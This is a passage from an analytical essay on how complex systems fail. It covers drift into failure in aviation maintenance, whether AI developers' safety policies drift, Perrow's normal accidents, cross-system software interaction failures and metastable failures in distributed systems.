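Sidney Dekker, who studies human factors in aviation, uses "drift into failure" to describe the slow movement of a whole operation towards the edge of its safe range. The pressures are the same ones Rasmussen describes, and, as in Vaughan's account, each success seems to justify the next step. But in Dekker's main example, the rules changed along with the practice, so nobody had to break them.

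Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* examines Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. A screw and nut, which both needed regular greasing, moved the horizontal part of the aircraft's tail, and the nut's thread had worn out.

| Year | Flight hours between greasings |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s, as the manufacturer recommended | 300 to 350 |
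| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | About 2,550 |

Committees with members from regulators, manufacturers and airlines shaped these maintenance standards. Dekker describes the steps as small, although the first in the table doubled the interval and the last raised it by more than half.

The longer interval also made a missed greasing more serious. Investigators found no evidence that mechanics had greased the screw adequately the last time it was due, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. At the original interval, missing one greasing would have left the screw without fresh grease for 600 or 700 hours.

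A separate check measured the wear directly. The manufacturer recommended it every 3,600 hours, but Alaska's interval grew from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. In 1997 mechanics found that this aircraft's wear was exactly at the permitted limit. They measured again, got a better figure and returned the aircraft to service. Nobody required the airline to record successive measurements, so, like the Patriot's operators, it lacked the figures it needed to estimate how long the part would last.

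Dekker argues that incident reports could not have revealed this drift. Missing a 2,500-hour check might have counted as an incident before 1985, but by 1996 a much longer interval was standard, so mechanics had no reason to report it.

### Whether AI developers are drifting

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the companies building advanced AI face the same dynamics. Its three historical cases are Challenger, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which software acting on faulty sensor data repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The paper applies four mechanisms from earlier research on organisations to AI developers.

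| Mechanism | Historical example | Claimed parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's delayed launch schedule meant that engineers had to prove a launch unsafe to stop it | Companies compete to release models, and the United States competes with China |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles returned safely with eroded O-rings | Models pass their tests and cause no disaster after release |
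| Structural secrecy | Operators at Three Mile Island handled small anomalies informally, without systematic reports | Safety teams' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release |
| Weaker independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's certification work | Companies define, run and enforce their own safety tests |

Barkett and colleagues chose the three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and all three ended in disaster. They acknowledge that such cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. They also concede that safety researchers' resignations and repeated policy changes are as consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions as with drift.

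The analogy also holds only if there is a norm to deviate from. NASA's engineers knew what performance they had expected of the O-rings, whereas AI developers have few settled standards. Barkett and colleagues respond that, without such standards, current industry practice becomes the standard. That would make it harder to notice drift, but also harder to establish that any has occurred.

As a partial test, they propose comparing successive versions of the companies' safety policies. A company that is learning should revise its policy in response to new safety information, whereas normalisation should produce revisions that follow competitive events.

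Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that general commitment and introduced public, non-binding safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review of the reports in some circumstances.

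Anthropic (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The policy itself attributes the change to a "collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on several developers. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

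The proposed test gives a mixed result. Doubts about the tests are safety information, but the behaviour of rival developers is the kind of competitive pressure Rasmussen describes. Anthropic also announced and explained version 3.0, a complete rewrite, whereas normalisation in Vaughan's sense happens without the participants noticing. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when its tests were ambiguous, the reverse of what NASA did with the O-rings.

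A smaller revision looks more like drift. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, just after completing one set three days late. Anthropic explained in its revision log that rushed evaluations are of lower quality. That is a sensible reason, but the airline also had one for each longer interval. Other revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic allowed the trust that helps choose its board to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. One company's log is too little evidence to tell whether such revisions reflect learning or normalisation, and a written policy does not show what staff do.

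### The problem of hindsight

Long (2025), in *Fallibility Realised is NOT 'Drift into Failure'*, objects that people treat an uneventful period as success, then call the same behaviour drift once something goes wrong.

The choice of cases makes this worse because investigators seldom study organisations without accidents, and Cook's accident reviews have the same gap. If nine organisations in ten relax some safety rule over a decade, investigators will find a relaxed rule before about nine accidents in ten, even if relaxing rules has no effect on safety. At Alaska Airlines, some of the changes that delayed greasing lengthened the interval between whole maintenance checks, which delayed other jobs too. If most such extensions do no harm, an extension alone is a poor warning of an accident. Dekker can reply that people inside the airline could not tell the dangerous extension from the harmless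 ones. That explains why the accident surprised them, but it does not help predict other accidents.

In a fair test, researchers would choose organisations before knowing which of them will have accidents. They would decide in advance what counts as a less safe practice, record both the rules and the actual work at regular intervals, and compare later accident rates. Where accidents are too rare to compare, they could measure physical damage instead, such as wear on the tail screw at airlines with different greasing intervals. Eick and colleagues came closer to such a test than the accident studies, because they had records for every module, including trouble-free ones, and used them to predict later faults.

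Reviewers who did not know the company or the date could judge whether each revision of an AI developer's policies loosened or tightened the rules. Researchers could then check whether loosening tended to follow rivals' releases or new test results, and whether the companies that loosened their rules most had more incidents later.

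## When parts interact in ways nobody planned

A leaking program or an ungreased screw can fail on its own. Premise 2 concerns how parts affect one another, which Cook left largely unexplained. Charles Perrow had already offered an explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his analysis of Three Mile Island.

### Perrow's two dimensions

In the encyclopedia summary *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow (2001) classifies systems by two properties. The first is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. It is high when one component serves several others, when there are many feedback loops, or when operators must infer the system's state from indirect readings. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage is complex in this sense. The opposite is a linear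 system, such as an assembly line, where a stoppage in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

The second property is tight coupling, meaning that parts depend on each other so closely that a problem in one spreads to others before anyone can step in. The steps of a tightly coupled process cannot wait or change order, and the only spares are those the designers provided. A university is loosely coupled because it can find a substitute for an absent lecturer or move the class.

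| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Most manufacturing | Dams |
| Complex | Universities | Nuclear plants |

Perrow argues that systems which are both complex and tightly coupled must sometimes have accidents:

1. Any part of a system can fail, including its design, its procedures and its operators.
2. Designers therefore add safeguards, such as spare parts and alarms.
3. In a complex system, two or more small failures will occasionally interact in a way that nobody foresaw. The safeguards do not cover that case, and the operators do not understand what they see.
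4. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before the operators can work it out.
5. Greater care cannot remove this possibility, so such an accident is "normal" for the system, however rare it is.

At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Perrow writes that the operators could easily have handled any one of them. Together, the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

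The number of possible combinations makes the third step plausible. A system of 1,000 parts contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. At one test a minute, testing every pair would take almost a year, and testing every group of three would take about 316 years. Most of these combinations are harmless, but designers cannot always tell in advance which ones are harmful.

Perrow's remedy is modularity, which means dividing a system into units that affect each other only through a few defined connections. If designers split the 1,000 parts into 20 modules of 50, they have to test 24,500 pairs of parts within modules and 190 pairs of modules, about a twentieth of the original number.

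The fifth step also depends on a dilemma about who should make decisions. In a tightly coupled system, decisions should be made centrally, because failures spread fast and only the people at the top can see the whole. But if the system is also complex, only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected interaction, so they should make the decisions. Perrow doubts that one organisation can do both at once.

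### Why an inevitable accident can still be rare

An accident can be inevitable over a long period and still be very unlikely in any one year. Suppose each nuclear plant has a one-in-10,000 chance of a system accident per year. Over 30 years, one plant has a 0.3% chance of an accident, but 400 plants have about a 70% chance of at least one.

The same arithmetic applies to a dam or any other system whose risk never falls to zero. Perrow's distinctive claim is that no amount of effort can remove the risk in a complex, tightly coupled system. He says that preventable accidents, in which a component simply fails, are "vastly more frequent" than system accidents. He puts the Challenger disaster, the toxic gas leak at Bhopal and the explosion at Chernobyl outside his theory because each involved large, avoidable mistakes by people.

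An accident also becomes a catastrophe only when other conditions are present. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because conditions such as an unfavorable wind or a large population nearby were missing.

### Four ways for trouble to spread

Engineers often use "cascade" and "interaction" loosely for several different patterns, which call for different remedies.

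In a common-cause failure, one event disables several parts, even if those parts don't affect each other. The faulty update that reached both servers in the earlier example caused this kind of failure, as can a worm that exploits a flaw in a widely used operating system. Perrow (2011), in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, wrote that about 90% of operating systems came from Microsoft, but thought the internet had survived this uniformity because computers still differed in their protective software, networks and servers. Such variety is the main defence against common-cause failures.

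In a cascade along a known dependency, one part fails and causes the parts that rely on it to fail too. For example, when a login service stops, customers can't log in to any website that uses it. *Does The Cloud Need Stabilizing?* (2018), which draws on a survey of 597 reports of cloud failures, classifies failures that begin in an outside service as a separate category. Engineers can prepare for them by deliberately switching off a service and observing how the others are affected.

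An unplanned interaction can cause a failure even when every component does what its designers intended, because those designers made wrong assumptions about the other components. At Google, a monitor that was no longer registered reported that the user-identity system was using zero resources. The quota system treated zero as the expected load and cut the identity system's resources, causing it to fail. Switching off each service in turn would not have revealed this problem, because it arose while both the monitor and the quota system were running. The failure then spread along known dependencies to YouTube and Gmail.

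A feedback loop can form between two programs when one reacts to the other's delay in a way that increases it. Flink, which processes streams of data, requests containers (shares of a machine's computing power) from YARN. When YARN took longer than half a second to respond, Flink repeated its unanswered requests and added new ones, which slowed YARN further and led to thousands of requests. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) describes faults that spread between components and reproduce themselves in a loop. When no part is broken, engineers can weaken such a loop by limiting repeated requests, but not by replacing a part.

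### What a study of cloud failures found

The Google and Flink cases come from *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023), the main study of unplanned interactions in cloud software. Tang and colleagues define a "cross-system interaction failure" as one caused by a discrepancy between two systems, neither of which is faulty by its own specification.

They first examined 55 public incident reports: 20 from Google, 20 from Microsoft's Azure and 15 from Amazon. They classified 11 (20%) as cross-system interaction failures. These lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and 8 of them also disrupted other services. The reports often gave few details, so the researchers had to use their judgement. If the 55 incidents were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 32%. Cloud companies usually publish reports only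 on their worst incidents, so the findings suggest that unplanned interactions cause a substantial minority of severe cloud failures.

Tang and colleagues also studied seven open-source programs that companies often run together. They searched the programs' public records for serious, resolved problems whose title or summary named at least two of the seven, and found 1,428. Two team members independently classified a random sample of 360. They identified 120 cross-system interaction failures and 26 dependency failures, in which one system failed on its own and the other could not handle the failure. The remaining 214 were not cross-system problems. The 120 cases show what interaction failures look like, but not what share of all software failures they make up, because the search only included reports that named at least two of the programs.

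| Where the mismatch lay | Failures | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Data passed between systems | 61 (51%) | Different names, addresses or formats for the same data (42 of 61) |
| Configuration and monitoring | 39 (32%) | One system ignored or overrode a setting (18 of 39) |
| Scheduling and allocation of resources | 20 (17%) | One system misused the other's interface (13 of 20) |

Many of the mismatches were mundane. HDFS, a system that stores files across many machines, gave compressed files a size of −1. Spark, a program for analysing large data sets, required every file to have a size of at least zero, so its jobs crashed on compressed files. Both rules were reasonable on their own. Programmers changed Spark to accept −1, but any other program that required non-negative sizes could still fail. About 40% of the fixes in the study likewise added a check or better error handling without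 repairing the interaction itself.

Tang and colleagues defined their 120 cases as ones in which both systems met their own specifications, so this cannot count as a finding. They do not seem to have applied the definition strictly. In one case, Hive, a program for querying stored data, ignored changes to Spark's settings because a bug left a flag unset, which looks like an ordinary fault in one program. The researchers also write elsewhere that there is "often" no strictly defined bug in either system, and they do not count the exceptions.

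*Perrow's "System Accidents"* points out that the interface between two parts can be regarded as a part of the system. On that view, the failure involving HDFS and Spark still had a single faulty part, the interface. But nobody was responsible for the interface as a whole, and an engineer who inspected the two programs separately could have approved both. Each team tested its own program against its own rules, and only 6% of Spark's integration tests ran it together with other systems.

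These failures differ from the ones Perrow had in mind, in which several parts fail and the failures interact. In the Spark case, nothing had failed beforehand. The failures support premise 2 in that the combined effect of two parts was not the sum of their separate effects. They give less support to the claim that such interactions are impossible to foresee. Tang and colleagues wrote a simple test that stored values through Spark or Hive and read them back through the other system or a different interface. With 422 input values, the test exposed 15 discrepancies in recent versions. Developers had acknowledged nine of these discrepancies when the study appeared.

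Engineers can also narrow the search by focusing on connectors, the modules that link one system to another. Connectors make up less than 5% of the code but received more than half of the fixes. *Mutiny! How does Kubernetes fail, and what can we do about it?* (2024) similarly recommends injecting faults into the components of Kubernetes itself, which manages programs across many machines. This is practical because there are fewer of these components than services running on Kubernetes, and engineers know how the components interact.

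The study complicates Perrow's advice to build systems from modules. The older cloud systems in an earlier data set came mostly from one project and shared a library. In that data set, 69% of the cross-system failures concerned scheduling and similar control functions, and data mismatches were less prominent. Newer cloud systems combine programs from separate teams, each with its own formats and conventions. Xu and Sun (2024), one of whom worked on the study, say in their talk *Cross-System Interaction Failures* that services are becoming smaller and simpler while their interactions grow more complex. Modularity still reduces the number of combinations to test, but in the example of the 20 modules, somebody has to test the 190 possible connections between them.

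### Organisations that run risky systems safely

The best-known objection to Perrow comes from research, begun by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, on organisations with very few accidents. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, these organisations ran complex systems under time pressure and did dangerous work, yet the best of them were nearly free of errors. The US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers are a standard example.

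These researchers attribute the results to how the organisations work. Staff train constantly, study small failures and defer to whoever knows most about a problem, whatever their rank. Authority also shifts with the situation, so senior officers may make the decisions in routine conditions while experienced operators take over in an emergency. If an organisation can do this reliably, Perrow's dilemma between central and local control is less serious than he thought.

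However, a long record without disasters is weak evidence that an organisation is safe, just as the shuttle's 24 safe flights were weak evidence. If ten organisations each had a one-in-100 chance of a disaster every year, about seven of them would have no disaster in 30 years, and researchers could mistake those seven for unusually safe organisations. Records of small errors are more informative. For example, a carrier launches and lands aircraft often enough for researchers to measure how well its crew performs.

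Perrow relies on the political scientist Scott Sagan, who compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system and found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, and organisations failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) also argues that the conclusions of high-reliability research have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

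Perrow and the high-reliability researchers disagree less than they appear to. High-reliability research shows that good organisation can make accidents much rarer, while Perrow claims that it cannot rule them out. His claim is hard to test, partly because even a very good safety record is compatible with it.

### Whether the theory can be wrong

Perrow used judgement to place industries on a chart of complexity and coupling. His signs of complexity include "limited understanding", which has no obvious unit of measurement, and he gives no rule for weighing one sign against another. An analyst who already knows that a plant has had a strange accident can therefore easily conclude that the plant was complex.

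The definition of a normal accident makes the theory even harder to refute. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) defines it as one in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe". In 1984, he expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years. Chernobyl exploded two years later, but in the 2012 paper he attributes it to management failures that complexity and coupling aided but did not cause, so it can't count as evidence for his theory. Three Mile Island, the case that started the theory, hardly fits the definition either. In his encyclopedia article, Perrow writes that people at all levels of the company that ran the plant did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He adds that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had, but the case can't be evidence for that.

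An absence of accidents therefore shows only that they are rare, and an accident at a badly run plant falls outside the theory. As with drift, a fair test would compare plants that researchers had scored for complexity and coupling before any accident. Perrow reports that a study of the petrochemical industry by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, which measured both, supported and extended his theory. Such comparisons can show that complexity and coupling raise the accident rate, but they cannot establish that no effort would bring it close to zero.

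Software is easier to measure. Perrow describes work by Alan MacCormack and colleagues, who measured how far a change to one component of a program affects the others. They found that programs written by scattered open-source developers were more modular than comparable programs written by teams working in one place. But they measured dependence in a program's design, and a failure can still spread in milliseconds through a program that scores well.

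People can also misjudge coupling in advance. Before 2000, many experts feared that programs that stored years as two digits would fail together and cause other systems to fail. Engineers corrected many of these programs in time. Others failed, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

### Accidents that start with how the military buys software

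A different objection is that many accidents that look like unforeseeable interactions come from known problems. Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* (*Texas National Security Review*) that both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers concentrate on what happens after a system enters service. Ding instead blames the way the US military acquires software. Contractors typically use a "waterfall" process, fixing the requirements first and then designing, building and testing in sequence. Future operators try the system only near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive.

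In July 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show how fast the altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings. In the mid-1970s, one of the contractor's engineers, who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator showing this rate.

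During the Iraq War in 2003, Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly fire incidents. They shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, and an American pilot destroyed a battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft. The Patriot's difficulty in telling friend from foe had already appeared in training exercises. Ding's third case is the 2017 collision of the USS *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The ship had confusing touch-screen controls, and the Navy had not consulted its own human factors specialists about the design.

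Ding compares these with planning software from Kessel Run, a US Air Force unit that develops programs through repeated trials with users. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, a surge of flights overloaded the software, and the team fixed it within 12 hours with users' help. This episode is weak evidence for the method, since the evacuation lasted only 17 days and a planning tool is much easier to change safely than a weapon.

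The accident cases are stronger, but Ding chose them after the accidents, as Vaughan and Dekker did theirs, so they cannot show how often the waterfall process leads to accidents. Some of Ding's evidence avoids hindsight. Government auditors finished their interviews about Aegis months before the *Vincennes* disaster, although they did not report the serious limits in its testing until three weeks after it.

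Ding also accepts that some of the evidence fits Perrow. When Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks, which contributed to the downing of the American aircraft. On the *Vincennes*, Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have received data on the wrong plane. Some accounts call this a freak occurrence, but Ding replies that the designers should have made the system alert operators to a changed number. The same event can therefore be classed as an unforeseen interaction or as a design omission.

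Perrow would accept most of Ding's account. In a 2008 draft of his paper on software, he writes that errors in specification and management matter much more for most systems than faulty code. He could class most of Ding's cases as preventable accidents, which he had always said were far more common. He could also raise the problem of hindsight, since he notes that nobody investigates the plants that had the same conditions but no accident. He also considers it nearly impossible to specify every interaction and use of a large software system, and better acquisition would not remove that difficulty. Ding says that poor acquisition can itself make a system complex and tightly coupled.

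This reply defends the theory by narrowing it. If most serious accidents come from known and preventable problems, unforeseeable interactions explain only a minority, and premise 3 needs other support. Interactions still matter for safety, because even a rare one can do great harm. But the tests on Spark and Hive and the ignored warnings about Aegis suggest that engineers can find many of them by testing connected systems together and listening to users.

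## Failures that continue after their trigger is gone

Flink's flood of repeated requests to YARN kept YARN slow. A loop like this can continue after its trigger is gone. A service may handle its ordinary load for months, be disrupted for a few seconds, and then do almost no useful work for hours, even though the load is back to normal.

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, gave the name "metastable failures" to failures that continue after their trigger is gone. They compare them to black swans, because nothing in a system's past suggests they will happen and they are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Brooker (2021) recommends the paper but thinks it overstates its novelty, since specialists in control systems, health care and operations research know the problem well. Software engineers had also seen such failures before,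 and used names such as "retry storm" and "death spiral", but had not treated them as one kind of failure.

### Three states of one system

The framework distinguishes three states:

- Stable: the load is low enough for the system to recover by itself from a temporary overload.
- Vulnerable: the system copes with its load as long as nothing disturbs it, but a temporary overload can tip it into lasting failure.
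- Metastable failure: the system stays overloaded and does very little useful work, even after the trigger has gone.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the vulnerable state with a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, a fast store that keeps copies of recent answers, is placed in front of it. If the cache can answer 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000 a second, because only 300 of them reach the database. If the cache then loses its contents at that load, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times what it can answer.

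The cache will stay almost empty if the web server times out database requests after one second and the database answers requests in order of arrival. The queue at the database grows by 2,700 requests a second, so after about a ninth of a second it holds 300 requests, which take the database a full second to answer. From then on, every answer arrives too late. The web server has already shown the user an error, and it discards the answer without storing it in the cache. The database keeps working at full speed on requests that have already timed out.

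How easily this happens depends on the traffic. The table shows the same database and cache under different loads.

| Client requests per second | Requests reaching the database at a 90% hit rate | Lowest hit rate at which the database keeps up |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 70% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 85% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 90% |

Below 300 requests a second, the system is stable because the database can handle the traffic without the cache. As traffic grows, the system can tolerate only smaller and smaller drops in the hit rate. Users don't notice, because the service responds just as quickly in every row of the table until the database nears its limit. This is the kind of gradual degradation premise 1 describes, although no component has got worse. It also resembles Rasmussen's model, in which people can see what they give up to stay safe but not how close they are to the boundary.

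Staying stable at 3,000 requests a second would take a database ten times as powerful, so operators have a good reason to accept the vulnerable state. Charapko (2024) argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that in some cases they cannot avoid it. He advises them to make their systems resistant to triggers and to protect vulnerable components.

### Load, capacity and amplification

Huang and colleagues extended the framework with a model of load and capacity, both measured in units of work per second. A system is overloaded when its load reaches its capacity. A trigger can overload a system by adding load, as when a celebrity posts a baby picture, or by removing capacity, as when a rack of servers fails.

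An ordinary overload ends when its trigger does. A metastable failure requires both a trigger and amplification, a feedback loop in which the overload makes itself worse. Each can either add load or remove capacity, which gives four combinations.

| | The loop adds load | The loop removes capacity |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger adds load | A surge slows the server, and clients resend their requests | A surge fills the memory, and the program spends more and more time clearing it |
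| The trigger removes capacity | A processor slows down, and clients resend their requests | A cache empties, and late answers keep it from filling again |

A loop can also add load by making each request require more work. In one outage at the music service Spotify, the software wrote extra log entries for every request that timed out, and the extra logging slowed it further.

Let *C* be the normal capacity and *L* the normal load. Let *w* be the greatest amplification possible, which is the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load times the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. Huang and colleagues prove that the system is stable if

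*L* < *C*/*w*.

In Charapko's example, a system has a capacity of 1,000 requests a second, a normal load of 750 and a stable limit of 500. That limit corresponds to *w* = 2, the value if clients resend each request at most once. A surge of 250 or more requests a second overloads the system. If resends have multiplied the load by less than 4/3 when the surge ends, the service recovers, because 750 × 4/3 = 1,000. If they have multiplied it by 1.5, the load is 1,125 and the overload continues, even though user demand has returned to normal.

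To be sure of recovery, the operators must now cut client traffic below 500 requests a second, even though the same system was handling 750 before the surge. Repairing the trigger therefore often fails to restore service. The operators can also raise the 500-request limit. A load of 750 would be stable with a capacity above 1,500 or a rule that reduced the amplification below 4/3. If clients may resend without limit, the model has no stable region.

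### When one second decides the outcome

Huang and colleagues also reproduced metastable failures on purpose. In one experiment, they ran a database on three servers and restricted the main server's processor for a few seconds. If the client software got no answer within three seconds, it tried again, up to four times.

| Processor capacity removed | Duration | Normal load (requests per second) | Outcome |
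|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | about 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | about 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that did not recover, the clients' attempts rose to about 20,000 a second, while successful requests fell by roughly 90%, to 600. The researchers let the workload run for 500 seconds to rule out a late recovery.

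This is the clearest evidence so far for premise 2. A difference of two percentage points in processor capacity, or of one second, separated a brief slowdown from an outage that did not end, and nobody could have guessed this from the size of the disturbance. However, the researchers show only one run for each setting, and a repeat close to the boundary between these outcomes could well produce the opposite result. The run with 30% less load suggests that the outcome is much easier to predict far from the boundary. Finding the boundary requires testing or modelling. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes tools that predict when a service is vulnerable.

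The cache experiments had a similar result. The researchers deleted the most popular items from a cache and counted a failure as metastable if the system had not recovered within an hour. At low loads the system recovered even after losing the whole cache, but at higher loads a smaller loss was enough to prevent recovery. Raising the request time limit from one second to two made the system less vulnerable to these failures, but a longer limit also means the software takes longer to notice a request that has really failed.

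At Twitter, where two of the researchers worked, a safety test triggered the failure. Engineers were putting a peak load on a mature core service that they stress-tested regularly. About 48 minutes into the test, more and more requests began to fail. The operators cut the load from minute 83 and again from minute 106. After minute 106, the load was over 20% lower than at minute 40, before the failures began, but the queue was more than 50% longer and the success rate was still falling. The service met its target again only after a restart.

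The loop at Twitter involved garbage collection, which frees memory a program no longer needs. Waiting jobs hold memory, so a long queue gives the garbage collector more to do. The collector then takes processor time from the jobs, which makes the queue longer. Similar incidents happened many times. Depending on which symptom they noticed, engineers sped up other services, changed the memory settings or added servers. These changes made the loop harder to trigger but did not remove it.

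### Rare among bugs, common among the worst outages

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports, more than 600 according to slides by Huang (2022), to find out how often metastable failures happen. They looked for a temporary trigger, a loop that kept the failure going, and typical remedies such as load shedding, in which operators turn requests away. They found 21 cases and added the one at Twitter, for a total of 22 from 11 organisations.

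Retries kept the failure going in more than half of the 21 public cases. Engineers' errors and latent bugs made up about 45% of the triggers, and about 35% of the incidents involved a load spike. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, but one at IBM lasted more than three days. Operators used load shedding in over half of the cases. Some also restarted servers, added capacity or changed a policy.

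About 45% of the incidents had more than one trigger. This only partly supports premise 3, that serious failures come from combinations, because more than half of the reports mention a single trigger. The number of triggers is a better test of the premise than the presence of a trigger, a vulnerable state and a feedback loop, since every metastable failure has all three by definition.

The count is approximate. Many reports give few details, and the researchers mark some of the 21 cases as only plausible. One case does not meet their definition because the system, a database cluster using 10% to 30% of its capacity, recovered by itself once the trigger was gone. That makes it an example of the stable state.

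Taken at face value, the 21 cases make up less than 4% of the 600 reports. The share is much higher among major outages. Huang and colleagues classified at least 4 of 15 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, as metastable. AWS's *Post-Event Summaries* cover only problems with broad and significant effects on customers, so this figure doesn't apply to smaller incidents. Still, a failure that persists after its trigger is gone may be more likely to become a major one.

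*Vicious Cycles in Distributed Software Systems* (2023), by Qian, Fan and colleagues, gives a slightly higher figure, five of AWS's 15 outages, because it adds one from October 2012. But the two counts measure different things. In a vicious cycle, an event degrades the system and the degradation causes more such events. The cycle doesn't have to involve overload or continue after its trigger is gone. In one case, a query needed more memory than the server had and crashed it. The client software then sent the query to another server, which crashed too. Blocking that query would have stopped the crashes, so the trigger was still present. Repeated requests of this sort accounted for 22% of the vicious cycles.

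Qian and colleagues mainly studied open-source software, where they could read the code. By searching for words such as "snowball" and "storm", they found 33 vicious cycles among 13,455 bug reports for 13 systems. Only one of the 3,655 important problems in an earlier study of similar software was a vicious cycle. These cycles are very rare among recorded bugs, though the search would have missed reports that described them in other words.

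In 60% of the 33 cases, error-handling software caused new errors. In one case, a cluster of 600 storage servers sent regular heartbeats to a coordinator. When the coordinator missed a heartbeat from one server, it marked the server as dead and began arranging new copies of its data. That work kept it from receiving heartbeats from other servers. It could not distinguish these delays from server failures, so it marked those servers as dead too and arranged still more copies, until the whole cluster crashed.

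A bug contributed to the crash by limiting how often a server could resend its heartbeat. Fixing the bug alone would not have been enough, because the repair work could still have exceeded the time limit if there was enough data to copy. The developers made three changes, but a similar failure appeared later. Across the 33 cases, 61% of the fixes included a major redesign, and the developers considered 27% of the fixes incomplete.

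These numbers are some evidence that ordinary bugs don't fully explain these failures. Many of the loops did contain a bug, which programmers fixed, but the fix often left the loop in place for another trigger to set off.

### Parts that recover alone but not together

Huang and colleagues write that the root cause of a metastable failure is an emergent behaviour of the system rather than a specific bug or hardware failure, which leaves engineers with nothing definite to look for. But *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, June 2026) proposes that there is a fault, and that it lies in how the parts are put together.

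The main example is a retry storm. Clients send 30 requests per time step to a server that can answer 35. Client software resends each unanswered request every four steps until it gets an answer. The server takes requests in order of arrival and treats copies like any other request.

If a surge doubles the clients' requests to 60 a step, the queue grows by 25 a step. What happens next depends on how long the surge lasts.

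If the surge lasts four steps, 100 requests are waiting when it ends. The server needs about three steps to work through them, so it answers every request before the four-step limit and the software sends no copies. The server answers 35 requests a step and receives 30 new ones, so the queue shrinks by five each step and is empty 20 steps after the surge ends.

If the surge lasts six steps, 150 requests are waiting, which is more than four steps' work, so the software starts to send second copies. The clients are back to 30 new requests a step, but with the copies the server soon receives 60, and the queue grows as fast as it did during the surge. Once the queue passes 280 requests, or eight steps' work, the software also sends third copies, and 90 requests arrive each step. The server still answers 35 requests a step, but when half of them are copies, it completes only 17 or 18 new requests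 while the clients send 30.

The tipping point in this example is a queue of 140 requests, the server's capacity multiplied by the time limit. Neither program has malfunctioned, and each by itself returns to normal after a disturbance. The server shortens its queue, and the resending software sends copies of requests so that fewer go unanswered. But the copies lengthen the server's queue, and newer requests wait while the server answers them.

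Farahbakhsh and colleagues call this arrangement a metastable fault. To define it, they give each part a number that measures its distance from its good states, which the part's own actions never increase. They also require that each part can settle once the parts that act on it have settled, which excludes combinations that could never work. A metastable fault is then a cycle of parts in which each can act on the next in a way that leaves it no closer to a good state, or even further from one.

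They prove that, under the assumptions of their model, a system without such a circle of harmful effects cannot have a metastable failure. A system that has one may still never fail, depending on scheduling, which includes everything that decides the order and timing of events, such as queues and timers. This fits the older chain from fault to failure, with the circle as a latent fault that inspecting any single part would not reveal. The result therefore supports premise 4, but it also gives engineers a way to search for these faults, by checking pairs of connected parts and seeing whether the harmful effects form a circle.

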